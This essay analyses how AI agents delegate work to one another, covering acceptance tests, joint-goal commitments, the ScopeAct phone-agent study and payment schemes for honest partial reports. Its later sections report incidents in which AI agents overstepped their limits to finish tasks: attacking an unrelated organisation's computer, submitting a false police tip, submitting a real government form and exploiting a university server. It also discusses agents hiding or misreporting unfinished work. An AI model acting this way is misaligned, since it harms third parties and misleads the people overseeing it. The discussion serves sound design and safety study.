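### Before the contractor accepts

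A principal who tells a contractor to "move the customer records to the new database by Friday" can add "because we are switching off the old one then, and we can't lose any customers". The explanation gives the contractor a reason to look for customers outside the main table.

Each agent in a chain has to pass on the purpose of the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations. It means the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can spread because each agent just forwards its instructions. The researchers want agents to recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous, and to challenge whoever made it or ask a person. For example, a copying agent that knows about the switch-off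 could ask whether any other tables hold customers.

Those questions take time the principal hoped to save by delegating. The purpose may also be confidential, for example if the firm is switching off the database because it plans to sell a division. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks requiring more context carry a greater privacy risk.

A purpose tells the contractor what to look for, but it may not settle when to stop. For that, the parties can agree on an acceptance test, a check that decides whether the task counts as done. A test for the migration could have three parts:

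- Someone other than the contractor searches every table in the old database for customers.
- Every customer found there is in the new database, with matching contents.
- The firm can send its invoices while the old database is disconnected.

A contractor that reads this test on Monday knows that copying the main table won't be enough. It can look at the older table, ask for a higher fee or decline the job.

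A test can also be too strict. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) found that the official checks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, reject valid results for five of its 116 task types. The check for maximum screen brightness requires a value of 255, although the phone's settings show 100 percent for anything from 249 up. Another check requires a merged note to have no filename extension, although the note-taking app adds one by default. Correcting the five checks changed up to 12 of each agent's 348 results. If payment depended on such a test, a contractor could do what the principal wanted and still earn nothing.

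Asking a contractor whether it can do the job is a weak check of its ability. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may be reluctant to reject a request, partly because of sycophancy, a tendency to please whoever they are talking to. Having the contractor migrate a few records as a trial gives better evidence. A random sample of 20 records has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one in the old format, but only if the principal draws the sample from every table.

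### Dividing work until someone can verify each piece

Tomašev and colleagues also propose dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each piece. They distinguish tasks by verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to check the outcome, and by reversibility, meaning how far anyone can undo the effects. The migration could have five pieces: listing the tables that hold customers, converting the old format, copying the records, running the firm without the old database for an hour, and deleting the old database. The contractor would need separate permission to start the deletion because nobody can reverse it.

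Dividing the work can reduce how much must be redone after a mistake. The earlier job has 50 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success. Suppose the contractor repeats failed work until it passes a perfect check.

| When the principal checks | Steps the contractor takes on average | Checks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after all 50 steps | 50 / 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 83 | 1.7 |
| After every 10 steps | 50 / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 55 | 5.5 |

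The extra checks save about 27 steps, so they are worthwhile if each takes less than about seven steps. But this assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A contractor that can't read the old format will fail again however small the pieces are, although the principal will find out sooner.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework and supports it with research on organisations and earlier AI systems. It does not test whether agents finish more of their work when they follow the framework. Dividing a task into pieces also leaves one of the earlier problems unsolved, because every piece can pass its check even when the list of pieces is incomplete.

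### The duty to tell the other party

A well-prepared contractor can still get stuck on Wednesday. In the early 1990s, the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque worked out what team members owe each other when this happens. They began with an individual's persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. For example, suppose the goal is to have all 1,000 records in the new database by Friday because the principal is going to switch off the old one. The goal becomes irrelevant if the principal is not going to switch off the old database.

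That rule isn't enough for two agents. If the contractor privately concluded that it couldn't convert the last 100 records, it could drop the goal while the principal went on relying on it. Cohen and Levesque's *joint* persistent goal prevents this with three conditions:

1. The two agents mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has p as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

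An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it has concluded that p is true, impossible or irrelevant and now has the goal of making this mutually believed.

Suppose the contractor discovers on Wednesday that it can't read the old format and that nobody else can convert the records by Friday. It can stop trying, but it has to make sure that the principal knows. An unopened email is not enough. If the principal replies "Understood, the old database stays on", both know that the goal is impossible, and the joint goal ends. Likewise, if the principal decides on Wednesday to keep the old database for another year, it has to tell the contractor, which might otherwise spend two days converting records for nothing.

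The definition fits inability well but treats the other causes differently. Inconvenience is not a reason to drop the goal, so a contractor that finds the last batch tedious has to continue unless the parties included a limit on effort in q. It also cannot stop just because it thinks the principal could finish. A contractor that mistakes 900 records for all of them presents a harder problem. It believes p is true, so it does its duty by reporting that the migration is complete. If the principal believes the report, the joint goal ends with 100 records missing, and neither party has broken the rule.

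The duty can also begin too late, because a contractor may have serious doubts long before it believes a task is impossible. Nicholas Jennings, another researcher on multi-agent systems, distinguished commitments, which are pledges to do something, from conventions, which are rules about when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. His social conventions cover what an agent owes the others when its commitment changes. Designers can choose rules that require an earlier warning.

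We can use the earlier payoffs to estimate when the contractor should give notice. Suppose the contractor has a chance h of converting the last batch itself, and will otherwise admit failure on Friday, when it is too late for anyone to finish. Continuing is worth 100h to the principal. If the contractor hands the work back on Wednesday, finishing it costs the principal 20, which leaves 80. The convention should therefore require notice once h falls below 80 percent, even if the contractor still expects to succeed.

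### Messages for success and failure

Reid Smith's Contract Net Protocol, published in 1980, gives agents standard messages for making and carrying out contracts. A manager announces a task, contractors bid for it, and the manager awards it to one or more of them. In a later version by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, the contractor ends by sending either a completion message, which can include the result, or a failure message with a reason.

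This version has no separate message for "900 out of 1,000". The contractor should report failure and give as the reason that 900 records have arrived and 100 remain. This is safer for the switch-off, because a program that reads only the message type will leave the old database on. Smith's original protocol also had interim reports, which a contractor could use on Wednesday to describe its progress while continuing to work.

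A delegated agent also needs a working way to report that it can't complete the task. SC World's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a security exercise in January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, making the task impossible. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise but couldn't, so it looked for other ways to complete it. The evaluation had internet access by mistake, and the model attacked an unrelated organisation's computer, which it seems to have taken for part of the exercise. A working exit would have given the model an alternative, though it might still have continued if it had another reason to.

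### ScopeAct: delegation with a way back

Zhang built ScopeAct, a system that operates Android phones, and tested it without some of these safeguards. GPT-6.1 Sol, a large model, acts as the principal, and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, acts as the contractor.

1. Sol divides the user's instruction into sub-goals. Each has a stopping condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed", and any text that Luna will need to enter.
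2. A program lists the actions available on the screen. Luna chooses one, or returns DONE if it judges that the stopping condition is met or BREAK if it can't continue reliably.
3. The program checks each DONE, for example by confirming that Luna has entered the required text. If the check passes, Luna starts the next sub-goal.
4. Control returns to Sol after a BREAK, when the program detects that Luna is stuck, or when Luna has taken 12 actions without handing back. Sol can then change the plan. Zhang calls this step Rescue.
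5. After the last sub-goal, Sol compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction. If anything is missing, it adds sub-goals and Luna continues. This step is Review.

Zhang ran ScopeAct and ten other systems on all 116 task types in AndroidWorld, using three versions of each. With a generous limit of 100 actions per task, ScopeAct completed 96.3 percent of the tasks, 3.4 percentage points more than the best competitor. The table shows the results when Zhang removed parts of the system.

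| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Model charges per task ($) | Time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ScopeAct | 96.3 | 0.104 | 98 |
| Without Rescue | 60.3 | 0.045 | 57 |
| Without Review | 74.4 | 0.060 | 75 |
| Without automatic interruptions | 95.1 | 0.110 | 104 |
| Sol chooses every action, with no sub-goals, Rescue or Review | 79.9 | 0.600 | 146 |

The drop without Review exaggerates how often the work was incomplete, because some tasks ask a question and the system usually had no opportunity to submit its answer without Review. Zhang therefore also looked at 254 runs that didn't involve questions and in which the version without Review had marked every planned sub-goal as complete. The task was still incomplete in 58 of them (23 percent), either because Sol's list had left something out or because Luna had wrongly reported a sub-goal as done. The full system completed 251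 of the same 254 tasks.

This is good evidence that clear stopping conditions for the parts don't replace a check of the whole. But the full system cost 73 percent more per task than the version without Review and took 23 seconds longer. Review added sub-goals in 215 of the 348 runs, and some of these additions may have been unnecessary. Sol may also plan less thoroughly when it can add work later. In the version without Review, Zhang told it that the last sub-goal had to complete the entire task.

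Rescue depends largely on the contractor handing work back. Luna initiated 296 of the 414 rescues, and the program triggered the others. When Zhang replaced Luna with Qwen3.5-9B, requests for help fell from 0.85 to 0.02 per task and the completion rate fell to 89.9 percent. Qwen may also have chosen worse actions, so the drop in requests might explain only part of the lower completion rate.

The delegation rules seem to matter more than the contractor's ability here. When Sol took over Luna's job but kept the rules, the system completed 96.8 percent of tasks, compared with 79.9 percent when Sol worked without the rules. However, another system that used Sol alone completed 88.8 percent, so a well-designed single agent can close about half of that gap.

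The advantage also shrinks when the agent is allowed fewer actions. Under AndroidWorld's official limits, which allow a median of 12 actions, ScopeAct completed 81.0 percent of tasks and the best competitor 79.3 percent. On tasks of medium difficulty, ScopeAct fell behind that competitor, completing 66.7 percent compared with 75.9 percent.

These tasks were short, averaging about 14 actions, and Zhang both designed and tested the system. Sol also reviews its own plan. If it misunderstood the instruction at the start, it could misunderstand it in the same way at the end, whereas a separate verifier might not.

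The experiments by Cemri and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues, described earlier, also support checking work against the overall objective and writing down the requirements.

### What a verifier and another round are worth

The migration example shows why a final check is valuable. Suppose again that the contractor moves all 1,000 records 70 percent of the time and otherwise stops at 900 without saying so. A separate verifier finds 90 percent of the gaps and never rejects a complete migration. If the principal sends the gaps back, the contractor fills 80 percent of them before Friday. The table gives the principal's average payoff before it pays anyone.

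| Arrangement | The principal can finish for 20 | The principal can't finish |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 10 |
| A verifier reports the gap to the principal | 86 | 64 |
| A verifier reports the gap, and the contractor tries again | 90 | 86 |

Most of the gain comes from learning of the gap early enough to keep the old database on. Another round adds only 4 when the principal can finish the work itself, but 22 when it can't. Automated judges often miss false claims of completion, but even a verifier that found only half of the gaps would raise the average from 10 to 52 for a principal that can finish the work.

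The same verifier makes it riskier for the contractor to stop early. If the principal pays only after acceptance, a contractor that leaves out the last batch now has a 90 percent chance of losing its payment, above the 60 percent needed to make finishing the better choice. But payment on acceptance doesn't help a contractor that lacks the skill to finish.

Somebody also has to check the work, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person can oversee only so many agents without getting tired and making mistakes. They say that for high-consequence work in critical fields, monitoring an AI contractor may cost so much that hiring a person is cheaper.

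### When an agent goes too far to finish

A contractor under pressure to complete a task may exceed its authority. Suppose it is migrating records, and the last 100 are in a folder that its account can't open. It finds an administrator's password in an old script, opens the folder and moves the records. The migration passes the acceptance test, which checks the result but not how the contractor achieved it.

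Anthropic published several cases of this kind on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

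The case that drew the most attention was a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and submitted the form. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

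This is a weaker example of pressure to finish than it first appears, because nothing blocked the model. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The failure had more to do with this incomplete list and with the model not recognising why a false police tip was unacceptable.

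Two other cases fit better. In PhillyVoice, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model submitted the form on the real government website. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the other case in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). When a university's scientific computing service returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used it to carry out the calculation. If the models had stopped and reported these obstacles, their tasks would have been incomplete, but the first wouldn't have submitted a form on the real website and the second wouldn't have exploited the university's server.

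Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Neither its report nor *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, shows how often agents overreach, since both describe selected incidents. But 25 of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception, so users shouldn't count on an agent to report its own overreach.

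Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not do. ScopeAct's contractor can choose only from a list of actions, but the program builds that list from whatever the screen allows. If the screen had a button for submitting a police tip, the button would normally be on the list. A list limits an agent's authority only if someone has decided which actions belong on it. With a narrow list, however, the contractor will get stuck more often on steps the principal would have allowed.

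### Paying for an honest partial report

The principal could also pay for honest reports of unfinished work. The contractor in the earlier example earns 50 for a complete migration and would have to spend 30 on the last batch. Suppose the principal offers m for 900 records with a truthful report of the remainder. It detects a hidden gap with probability x and an unauthorised shortcut with the same probability, and it pays nothing if it detects either.

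- A contractor that can't finish within its authority gets m for reporting, and expects 50(1 − x) from hiding the gap or taking the shortcut. It prefers to report if m is greater than 50(1 − x).
- A contractor that can finish properly earns 20 by doing so. It prefers this to reporting a shortfall if m is less than 20.

Both can hold only if 50(1 − x) is less than 20, so x must be above 0.6. With x at 0.7, any payment between 15 and 20 works. Contractors that can finish will do so, and the others will report the gap.

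If the principal pays nothing for a partial result (m = 0), a contractor that can't finish gains nothing by reporting that. Larger penalties could deter it from hiding the unfinished work, but they would also make it less willing to accept difficult jobs.

If x is only 0.5, no value of m gives both results, because even a contractor that could finish would rather stop silently. The principal can still offer slightly more than 25 for an honest report. It would get fewer completed migrations than it could with better detection, but it would know about the missing records and could finish the job itself. This works well if finishing costs the principal 20, but poorly if the principal can't read the old format either.

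The principal should make the payment depend on the 900 records as well as the report, so that a contractor can't get paid for doing nothing. It should also pay less if the contractor stops earlier. Otherwise, 500 records would earn as much as 900.

Developers face a similar choice when they set rewards in training. iXBT reports that Anthropic is revising its training environments so that models don't get rewarded for working around restrictions. The company has also stopped giving models live internet access in internal evaluations until it trusts its safeguards, and has added tools that detect such workarounds. In Anthropic's tests, the tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about these cases, and the tools may miss new kinds of shortcuts.

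Anthropic hasn't yet shown what the revised training does to completion rates. A reward for stopping honestly could reduce both false reports and overreach. But if it is too close in size to the reward for finishing, a model could learn to hand work back at the first difficult record.
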